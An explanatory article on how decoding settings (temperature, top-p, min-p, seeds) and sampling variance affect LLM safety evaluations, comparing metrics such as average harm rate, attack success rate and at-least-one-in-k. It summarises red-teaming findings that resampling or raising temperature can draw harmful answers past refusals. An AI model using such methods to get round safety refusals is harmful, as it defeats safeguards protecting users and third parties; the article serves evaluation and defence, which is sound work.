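# How to account for decoding settings and sampling variance when evaluating language model safety

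## Why one model can give both a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question typed into a chat window, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, and other software picks one. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or building a weapon. A safety evaluation measures how reliably a model refuses, usually by sending it a list of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers.

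Whether a model answers a prompt safely depends partly on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent the same model one request for a copyrighted passage 20 times, changing only the settings that govern the random choice of words. Ten responses refused, seven gave limited help with caveats, and three complied in full. An evaluator who had sent the request once could have recorded any of these outcomes. Copyright is an extreme case. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label for 89.3% of the 112 copyright-related prompts in Larsen's set, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. An evaluator cannot tell from a single response whether a prompt gets consistent responses.

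### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the experiments in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), this loop ended when the model produced a special end token or the text reached a maximum length. Chat systems stop in the same way.

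The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and all earlier tokens. A 200-token response involves 200 selections, and an early selection changes the probabilities of all later ones. Responses tend to continue as refusals after "I'm sorry" and as answers after "Sure". Two runs with the same prompt and model parameters can therefore diverge at a single token.

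The softmax gives every token a probability above zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) connects this property with the incoherent text that unrestricted sampling can produce. The same property means that when software samples from the full distribution, every possible response, including harmful ones, has some chance of appearing. Safety training can make the chance of a harmful response very small, but not zero.

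### The decoding settings

Decoding settings are the choices that turn a model's next-token probabilities into text: temperature, truncation rules, length limit and seed.

**Greedy decoding** takes chance out of the selection by always choosing the most probable token. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, write it as

$$g_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}, g_{<t})$$

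where $g_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $g_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already chosen. Users normally request it by setting the temperature to 0. In principle the same prompt then always yields the same response, though small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware can break the rule in practice.

**Temperature** is a number $T$ that divides the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability becomes

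$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher values flatten the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$ because it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

**Truncation** removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the survivors so that they again add up to 1. Holtzman and colleagues argued for it because the tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable alone but together probable enough to derail a text. Evaluators will meet these rules most often:

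- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the leading token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, suggest a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

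Top-k always keeps the same number of candidates, while the other two rules keep a single token where the model's probabilities are sharply peaked and perhaps hundreds where they are flat. Because the remaining probabilities are rescaled, truncation can also make a token more likely, including the first word of a harmful answer. For example, if a rule removes tokens with a combined probability of 0.10, a remaining token with probability 0.30 rises to about 0.33.

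The **seed** is the number that starts the software's random number generator. If everything else is held fixed, reusing a seed should reproduce the same responses, while changing it samples again from the same distribution. The seed therefore determines which of the possible responses the evaluator sees, but doesn't change how safe the model is.

The **length limit** caps the number of tokens in a response. Howard and colleagues set it to 128 new tokens and Larsen set it to 512, so a response that turned harmful at the 300th token would look harmless under the shorter limit. Larsen also lists top-p as 1.0 and top-k as −1, which disables both rules. A settings list needs such entries because readers otherwise can't tell whether a rule was disabled or its setting was accidentally left out.

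### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a model receives a harmful request and only two first tokens are possible. One begins a refusal and has probability 0.97, and the other begins a compliant answer and has probability 0.03.

Greedy decoding always picks the refusal token, so the chance of starting to comply falls from 3% to zero. At $T = 1$, the odds of refusal are 0.97 to 0.03, or about 32 to 1, and changing the temperature raises these odds to the power $1/T$. At $T = 0.5$ the odds are squared to about 1,045 to 1, so the chance of compliance is roughly 0.1%. At $T = 1.5$ the power is two thirds, which reduces the odds to about 10 to 1 and raises the chance of compliance to about 9%.

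At $T = 1$, top-p at 0.95 brings the chance of sampling the compliance token back to zero, because the refusal token alone has a probability of 0.97 and top-p discards the other token. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 has the same effect, since its threshold is 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485 and the compliance token's probability is below that.

Both results change at a higher temperature. Nguyen and colleagues describe min-p as acting on the probabilities after temperature is applied. If top-p does the same, the refusal token's probability is 0.91 when either rule is applied at $T = 1.5$. This is below top-p's cutoff of 0.95, so top-p keeps both tokens. Min-p also keeps both, because its threshold is now about 0.046 and the compliance token's probability has risen to 0.09.

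| Decoding settings | Chance of starting to comply |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | about 0.1% |
| Temperature 1.0, no truncation | 3% |
| Temperature 1.5, no truncation | about 9% |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.0, min-p 0.05 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95 | about 9% |
| Temperature 1.5, min-p 0.05 | about 9% |

The example simplifies refusal to illustrate the arithmetic of decoding. Real models can begin a refusal in many ways, and the first token does not determine the rest of the response. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of unsafe instructions, counts a response as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that helps with it, even if it begins with an apology and a refusal. A response that begins with "Sure" but provides nothing useful counts as a refusal.

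Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of the responses that open with a refusal go on to give harmful help, as do 80% of those that open with compliance. The chance of a harmful response at $T = 1$ is then 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.80, or about 3.4%, and more than a quarter of it comes from responses that began by refusing. Temperature would change the 1% and the 80% as well, because it affects every later draw, and a very high setting can turn a would-be harmful answer into gibberish. Much still depends on the opening, however. Howard and colleagues observe that a few greedily decoded tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing, which fits earlier work that found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response.

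### What an ordinary safety benchmark records

SORRY-Bench, a typical safety benchmark, has a base set of 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. The model under test responds to each instruction, and an automated judge, which can be a classifier or a language model, labels the response as fulfilment (harmful) or refusal (safe). The score is the share of instructions that the model fulfilled. Xie and colleagues built their judge by fine-tuning a small language model on human labels, since people could not read every response from the more than 50 models they tested. Software called the harness sends the prompts, collects the responses and computes the score. It also passes the decoding settings to the model, including any that the evaluator didn't think to specify.

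Many studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests counted as answered. The name comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that some studies sample one response per request and count the request as answered if that response is harmful, while others sample several hundred and count it if any of them is harmful. Readers can interpret an ASR only if they know how many samples were allowed per request and which judge labelled them.

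According to Larsen, safety benchmarks typically test each prompt once. What such a test records for a prompt is a yes or a no. The quantity behind it is the prompt's harm probability: the chance that one response to that prompt, at given decoding settings, is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define almost the same quantity under the name of query-risk,

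$$Q(c) = \Pr_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[h(x; c) = 1\right]$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a response drawn from the model's distribution $p$ for that prompt, and $h$ equals 1 when the judge labels the response harmful. The one difference lies in $h$. Chouldechova and colleagues keep the judge apart from the criterion that it is meant to apply, and the distinction is worth preserving: harm probability concerns responses that really are harmful, and a judge's labels provide an estimate of it.

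Testing one response per prompt can hide what happens when users ask again. Suppose a benchmark has 440 requests that all behave like the two-token example, and every compliant opening leads to a harmful answer. Greedy decoding produces no harmful answers. Sampling once per request at temperature 1.0 produces about 13, or 3%, and repeating the run with a new seed produces a similar number, mostly for different requests. At temperature 1.5, the number is about 39. Now suppose a second model always answers 13 of the requests and never answers the other 427. A single run at temperature 1.0 gives about the same result for both models, but users who repeat a refused request can eventually get a harmful answer only from the first.

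If greedy decoding is truly deterministic, each prompt has only one possible response, so its harm probability is either 0 or 1. A greedy benchmark score is then exact for those prompts at that setting, but it does not measure the 3% harm probability that would have appeared under sampling.

### Four sources of variation

In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the label behind each entry in a benchmark's results is

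$$J\left(L(P; \phi)_k; P\right)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $L$ is the system under test, $\phi$ is its configuration, $k$ is the index of the sampled response, and $J$ is the judge. Even when the system is fixed, a safety score can change because the prompts, the sampled responses, the configuration or the judge changed, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

The list of prompts represents a much larger population of harmful requests, and another list of the same size would give a different percentage. The result depends on the wording of the prompts as well as their topics. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary, non-adversarial rewrites of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Using more prompts, or prompts that better represent what users send, reduces this uncertainty, but sampling the same prompts more often does not.

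A model's answers can vary even when the prompt and settings stay fixed and only the seed changes. Larsen compared five seeds on 876 prompts at temperature 1.0. The label changed at least once for 12.6% of prompts with Gemma 3 12B, the most consistent of four models, and for 23.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Those figures include some inconsistency in the judge. Sampling each prompt repeatedly addresses the variation between seeds.

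Unlike seeds, decoding settings change the harm probability itself. Ten thousand responses at temperature 0.7 give a precise estimate for that temperature but none for 1.5, where Howard and colleagues, among others, have found that refusals can weaken. An evaluator has to choose settings deliberately, and test several if users can change them. Chouldechova and colleagues also include in $\phi$ the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. It is not a decoding setting, but a comparison between decoding settings has to hold it constant.

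Wan and colleagues gave identical responses to eight judges. For the same 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate was 1.9% with one classifier and 7.7% with another. A language model used as a judge also has decoding settings, and Larsen's judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Labelling each response several times can average out that inconsistency, but collecting more responses won't correct a judge that consistently errs in one direction.

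Larsen's copyright request shows how easily these sources of variation can be mixed. Its 20 responses came from five seeds at each of four temperatures, so the split of ten, seven and three reflects both random sampling and the effect of temperature, and the judge may also have affected it. The result shows that one model can produce all three kinds of answer to one prompt, but estimating the prompt's harm probability at a particular temperature would require many responses at that temperature alone.

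## Deciding what the evaluation should measure

In a test set of several hundred prompts, each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, and that probability can change with the decoding settings. An evaluator has to summarise these probabilities in a few numbers, and the right summary depends on who will use it. The operator of a customer-service chatbot wants to know how many harmful answers to expect in a month. A bank worried about a persistent fraudster wants to know how likely he is to get a harmful answer if he asks thirty times. Two models can have the same expected number of harmful answers per month but differ greatly in how likely they are to give one within thirty attempts.

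### The metrics and their formulas

Let $p_i(\phi)$ be the harm probability of prompt $i$ at decoding settings $\phi$, and let $n$ be the number of prompts. The **average harm rate** is

$$\bar{p}(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(\phi)$$

The expected number of incidents is the rate of harmful answers multiplied by the number of requests. If users send 50,000 harmful requests a month and the rate is 1%, the operator should expect about 500 harmful answers, provided the test prompts resemble what users send. Very small rates matter at scale. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average.

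An average gives every prompt equal weight, whatever the stakes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the most serious involved stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Evaluators should report the success rate for each such task alongside the average.

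The **at-least-one-in-k rate** describes what a user who retries will get:

$$R_k(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1 - p_i(\phi))^k\right]$$

Here $(1-p_i)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent responses are all safe. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance of harm per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one harmful response over 90 attempts. The formula applies to a user who resends the same prompt in a fresh conversation, but not to one who rewords the request after each refusal.

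Programmers call this metric pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents that deal with customers, associates it with tasks such as coding, where tests can check each attempt. The ability to check answers also matters for harm, because a user who can't tell working instructions from wrong ones gains less from 100 answers than $R_{100}$ suggests.

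The **worst-setting rate** describes what a user can get by choosing the most harmful of the tested settings $\Phi$ and keeping it for every prompt:

$$W = \max_{\phi \in \Phi}\ \bar{p}(\phi)$$

An evaluator who picks the largest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate $W$. $W$ also differs from the share of prompts that yield harm under at least one setting, which is usually larger because different settings can fail on different prompts. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured this gap for attack configurations rather than decoding settings. On one model, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of 100 prompts, while at least one configuration succeeded on 88%. The mean success rate over all nine configurations was only 39.7%, so the best one was far from typical.

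The share of prompts that fail under at least one setting needs a control, because trying 20 settings once each also gives 20 chances for a harmful response. If the settings made no difference, this share would equal the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in 20 draws at a single setting. An evaluator can separate the effect of changing settings from the effect of repeated sampling by also drawing 20 responses per prompt at one fixed setting.

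Some evaluators care most about the worst prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a **high quantile** of harm probability, $Q(N)$, as the level that only one prompt in $N$ reaches or exceeds:

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\,p(x) \geq Q(N)\,\right] = \frac{1}{N}$$

$Q(100)$ indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of 100 prompts will be, and $Q(10{,}000)$ does the same for 10,000. Jones and colleagues also use a simpler related metric, the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

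The **share of prompts harmful on every sample** picks out consistent failures:

$$E_k(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(\phi)^k$$

*τ-bench* proposed the pass^k metric for work such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability the same way, as the fraction of tasks that an agent completes on all its runs. If a safe response counts as a success, pass^k is the share of prompts that stay safe through all $k$ samples. This equals $1 - R_k$, where $R_k$ is the share of prompts that get at least one unsafe response in $k$ samples.

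*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers evaluating AI agents report only pass@1, the counterpart of the average harm rate, and too often estimate it from a single run.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models both have an average harm rate of 1%. Model A has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response to each prompt. Model B always produces a harmful response to one prompt in a hundred and never does for the other 99.

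| Metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 1% | 1% |
| At-least-one-in-10 rate | 9.6% | 1% |
| At-least-one-in-100 rate | 63% | 1% |
| Harm probability of the worst 1% of prompts | 1% | 100% |
| Share of prompts harmful on all 100 samples | practically 0 | 1% |

The models are equally bad for an operator whose users make each request only once. Model A is worse if users retry, because they will probably get a harmful answer to any request within 100 attempts. Model B is worse if a single answer to its failing prompt would be a disaster, because the first person to ask will get one. Model B is also easier to fix, because its developer can find that prompt and train the model to refuse it.

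The two models also need different tests. For each model, a single run over 100 prompts drawn at random from a large population has a 37% chance of finding no harm. Sampling the same 100 prompts again will soon reveal harm from model A. But if the 100 prompts include none that model B fails on, resampling won't find its failures, and the evaluator needs new prompts.

A and B are the extreme cases. Because $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply at first and then levels off as $p$ grows, spreading harm evenly over the prompts gives the highest possible $R_k$ for a given average, and concentrating it in prompts that always fail gives the lowest:

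$$\bar{p} \;\leq\; R_k \;\leq\; 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

A reader who knows only that a model averages 1% can therefore place its at-least-one-in-100 rate no more precisely than between 1% and 63%.

Real systems fall between the extremes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports both metrics for a system whose mean attack success rate was 50.0%. With three samples per request, the at-least-one rate was 72%, and it could have been from 50% to 87.5%. In CAISI's test, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every case had been equally vulnerable, 25 attempts would have raised it to almost 100%, so some cases must have been far more resistant than the average.

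The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer of 313 harmful requests than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples per request, but more after 1,000. At 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Published papers use the same name, attack success rate (ASR), for many of these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons between ASRs often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, an evaluator has to specify what counts as harm, which population of requests the test represents, what access and resources the attacker has, and how several attempts combine into one verdict per request.

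They then set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its own probability accurately. In their medical analogy, nobody would call a new drug better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old drug's three-year rate. Enrolling more patients would make both rates more precise but would not make them comparable.

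A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model. The paper's method got 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the one to judge. The rival got one response per request. If each response to a request had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts would produce at least one harmful response 98% of the time, so the two scores can't show which method is more effective.

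Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra attempts. They tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 responses per request at each of 49 settings. When they counted one response per request, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 0.2 at every setting except the highest temperatures. When they counted an attack as successful if any of the 49 responses was harmful, the ASR rose with temperature and with looser truncation.

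The difference comes from how individual prompts responded to temperature. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to yield harm, while others went from a practically zero probability to a slightly higher one. The models became less like model B and more like model A. A higher temperature can therefore help a user who retries even if the average harm rate stays the same, so an evaluator who picks the worst setting by its average may miss the one that is worst under repeated attempts.

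That analysis assumed a perfect judge, which real evaluations lack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests from Llama 2 7B at temperature 0.8 and counted a request as answered if the evaluation judged at least one response a success. The ASR was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model with a scoring guide. One author, reading informally, put it at about 42%. Some of the responses that passed the phrase check were incoherent.

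Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. For one system, the judge misses more harmful responses than it wrongly flags harmless ones, giving an ASR of 0.46. For the other, it does the reverse, giving an ASR of 0.60.

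Prompts can undermine validity too. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering one would clearly have violated the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A high ASR on such prompts is weak evidence about a model's safety.

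### How large k should be

A serious objection to the at-least-one-in-$k$ rate is that, with enough samples from the full distribution, every model would look completely unsafe. Under such sampling, each prompt's harm probability $p$ is above zero, so $1-(1-p)^k$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. An evaluator who wanted a bad score could get one by drawing more samples.

In practice, reaching that limit can take a very large number of samples. After 10,000 samples per request, the five models that Angell and colleagues tested still ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%, so the metric still distinguished them. The objection does show that no value of $k$ is neutral, since the ranking of Llama and Qwen depended on it, and evaluators have to justify the value they choose.

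Evaluators should justify the number of attempts they test by stating which user they have in mind and what that user's budget is. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and says it helps to include the threat actors they are considering and the assumptions they are making. CAISI considers repeated attempts relevant where an attacker can make them without significant cost. A curious user might try three times, while someone allowed 50 messages a day could make 350 attempts in a week. Someone running a downloaded model has no message limit and is constrained mainly by computing costs.

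A budget also shows how safe each prompt has to be. To keep the chance of any harmful answer in $k$ attempts below $\varepsilon$, a prompt needs a harm probability of at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/k} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{k}$$

To keep the chance of at least one harmful response below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.26% for a user who makes 20 independent attempts and about 0.0005% for one who makes 10,000. A developer can argue about whether a user would realistically make 10,000 attempts, which is more useful than arguing about whether the model is "safe".

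$k$ counts one person's attempts at one request, so it shouldn't be set to a service's total traffic. The expected number of incidents across a whole service is the average harm rate multiplied by the number of requests. Jones and colleagues also define an aggregate risk, the chance that $N$ queries with one response each produce any harm, as $1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$. If the queries are independent random draws, this risk depends only on the average harm rate, so it can't distinguish model A from model B.

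If evaluators can't agree on which kind of user to model, they can report $R_k$ as a curve over many values of $k$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend this after finding that changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned one attack method's 32-point lead over another into a 50-point deficit. They didn't repeat the experiment to see how much of that change was due to chance. *Fair ASR* (2026) defines such a curve for attacks that share a budget of calls to the model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) offers a single number, in which a success counts for less the more steps it took. A single number makes ranking easier, but it fixes how much an extra attempt should matter. A curve is better when several kinds of user are plausible, because readers can apply their own budget.

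### Matching the metric to the purpose

| Purpose | Metric | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast incidents in ordinary use | Average harm rate, multiplied by expected requests | How well the prompts represent real use, and the settings users get |
| Assess protection against a user who retries | At-least-one-in-k rate | The value of $k$ and the user it represents |
| Assess protection against a user who changes settings | Worst-setting rate | Every setting tested |
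| Assess protection against a user who does both | Highest at-least-one-in-k rate among the settings | The value of $k$ and every setting tested |
| Find out how dangerous the worst prompts are | High quantile of harm probability | The quantile and the source of the prompts |
| Find consistent failures to repair | Share of prompts harmful on every sample | The number of samples per prompt |
| Compare two models | The metric that fits the intended claim, computed identically for both | The judge's error rates on each model |

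## Choosing the decoding settings to test

Every harm rate is measured at particular decoding settings, so an evaluator has to choose the settings before collecting responses. The three main designs are a single run with greedy decoding, a single sampled run at the developer's recommended settings, and a sweep, which repeats the test at many settings. With 300 prompts, either single run requires 300 responses, while a sweep of 12 settings requires at least 3,600.

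### One greedy run

Greedy decoding takes little compute because repeated runs add little. When Larsen ran Llama 3.1 8B five times at temperature 0, a single response's label matched the majority label 98.7% of the time. Greedy scores are also comparable with many older ones, since safety benchmarks often use temperature 0, as Broadwater (2026) observes in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. They lose this advantage when the older score came from sampling. For example, Xie and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 for SORRY-Bench, so a greedy run on their 440 instructions would not match their method.

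Greedy decoding can miss harm probabilities much larger than the 3% in the two-token example. Suppose the first token is a refusing one with probability 0.6 or a compliant one with probability 0.4, and this token determines whether the response is harmful. The prompt's harm probability at temperature 1.0 is then 0.4, but a greedy run scores it as 0. A user who sampled five responses at that temperature would have a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the two probabilities were swapped, the harm probability would be 0.6 and the greedy score would be 1.

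Greedy decoding can pick the less likely outcome. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with one stock refusal, with probability 0.4, or complies in one of three ways, each with probability 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the refusal, although 60% of sampled responses would be harmful. Greedy scores will tend to understate harm for any model that refuses in a few fixed phrases but complies in many different ways.

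Over a whole test set, these errors can cancel. If half the prompts have a harm probability of 0.4 and get a greedy score of 0, and the other half have 0.6 and get a score of 1, the greedy average is 50%, the same as the average harm rate under sampling. But if every prompt has a harm probability of 0.4 and gets a greedy score of 0, the greedy average is 0% and the sampled one is about 40%. An evaluator can't tell from the greedy run alone whether its average is close to the sampled one.

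### One run at the recommended settings

Some developers publish recommended decoding settings for their models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists those for the Qwen3 family of open-weight models as temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. A sampled run at those values estimates the average harm rate for users who follow the recommendation. It takes no more compute than a greedy run, but the result varies more from one seed to the next.

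When an evaluator compares several models this way, each may have different recommended settings. The evaluator can test each model at its own settings, which shows how safe it is as its users normally run it, or test all of them at the same settings, which is simpler to reproduce. Xie and colleagues used the same settings for most of their 56 models, with temperature 0.7, top-p 1.0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. But the same temperature doesn't make all models equally random, because its effect depends on the gaps between a model's token scores. Xie and colleagues also caution that fixed decoding settings may not fully capture how safely a model behaves.

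Testing a model at one decoding setting doesn't measure what happens to users who choose another. Whether a sweep of settings is worth running depends on how much harm changes with the settings, and published results conflict on this.

### Temperature can change individual prompts without raising the average

Larsen's study (December 2025, revised 2026) separates the effect of temperature from that of the seed. It covers four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts are plain harmful requests without adversarial wording, 491 from the AdvBench collection and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 responses. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

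Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses, which varied in both temperature and seed. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed among the five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
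| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

For all four models, the largest increase is between temperatures 0 and 0.3, so even a low temperature removes much of the stability of greedy decoding. The changes at temperature 0 come from numerical differences between runs and from the judge's inconsistency.

Average compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, where the models fully complied in 3.0% of responses. But the share of prompts with inconsistent labels was about two and a half times as large at 1.0 as at 0. An evaluator who looked only at average compliance would miss this inconsistency and might conclude that a high temperature made the models safer.

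Larsen suggests that some responses at temperature 1.0 may have been too incoherent to help anyone. Some full answers may also have become partial ones, which the compliance rate doesn't count. Even without either effect, the average could stay level. In the two-token example, a higher temperature moves both probabilities towards one half, so the model becomes more likely to answer prompts it usually refuses and less likely to answer the rest.

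Users who retry an unstable prompt can often get a compliant answer. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 (about 13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For those combinations, Larsen estimates that a compliant answer takes a median of two attempts. The estimate excludes combinations whose chance of compliance was too small to show up in 20 responses, so it describes the easiest cases.

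Some of the instability comes from having three labels. On average across the models, 24.9% of prompts changed label over the 20 responses. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as harmful and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. Most benchmarks use only two labels, so these lower figures better indicate how much instability their evaluators would see.

Broadwater also found that temperature had little effect on the average. In the first part of the study, one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, responded repeatedly to a fixed set of prompts. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The failures include gibberish and responses that avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it, so these rates are not average harm rates.

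In the second part, Broadwater tested four models on about 90 other prompts at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Failure rates stayed roughly level for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. For GPT-OSS 20B, the rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. But most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish (6.1% of responses), and only 1.7% of responses were harmful or failed to refuse. Most of the fall must therefore have come from less gibberish, so it is weak evidence that the model became safer.

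The choice of prompts mattered far more than temperature. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed on 5.5% of responses in the first part and 19.5% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 added only about two points. An evaluator with a limited budget may learn more from using better prompts than from testing more temperatures.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, claims that the effect of temperature grows with more samples per prompt. The nearly level failure rates in the fuller account don't support this. Extra samples make rare failures easier to see but can't change a prompt's harm probability.

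### Where harm does rise with temperature

Other researchers have found larger effects. In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that changing only the decoding settings could substantially raise harmful output from the open models of the time. Two studies from 2026 report an effect in the same direction.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two reasoning models with extra safety training, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. Attack success rates generally rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the strongest effect, while top-p and top-k mattered less except at very high values. The increase was sharpest on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarially worded requests, at temperatures above 0.8.

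*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that attack success rose with temperature for most of the models tested, but the size of the effect varied widely between them. Severity scores for the harmful answers also worsened, by more than the attack success rate alone would suggest. Harmful answers at higher temperatures often contained more specific operational detail, a change that a benchmark would miss if it only counted harmful answers.

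Differences in the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Larsen used plain requests, while both studies that found a clear rise used adversarial ones. In the two-token example, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increases a harm probability of 3% to about 9%, but a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 0.05%. If adversarial wording raises a prompt's harm probability from almost nothing to a few per cent, temperature will also have a larger effect in percentage points. The studies also used different models and judges, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Even so, an evaluator who finds no temperature effect on plain requests shouldn't assume there is none on adversarial ones.

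The results from Larsen and Broadwater may not hold for current frontier models. They tested mostly small open-weight models, and the one large commercial model, GPT-4o, is now old. Larsen warns that larger or closed models may behave differently.

### When one greedy run is enough

A greedy run is best justified when an evaluation's conclusion depends on the test set as a whole. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) drew a conclusion of this kind in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, where they used one greedy response per prompt to test a detector, a program that predicts from a model's internal signals whether a prompt is harmful. To check the conclusion, they sampled five more responses to each of 200 harmful prompts from each of three models at temperature 1.0, and labelled all 3,000 with the same judge.

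Luo and colleagues used the AUROC to test whether the detector gave higher scores to the prompts that produced harmful answers. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that produced a harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the adversarial prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.220 with the greedy labels and between 0.175 and 0.257 with each of the five new sets of labels. The detector tended to give lower scores to the successful prompts with all six sets, so one greedy response per prompt had been enough to establish the result. This doesn't show that one greedy run can rank models by safety, because the result is about how a detector ranks prompts.

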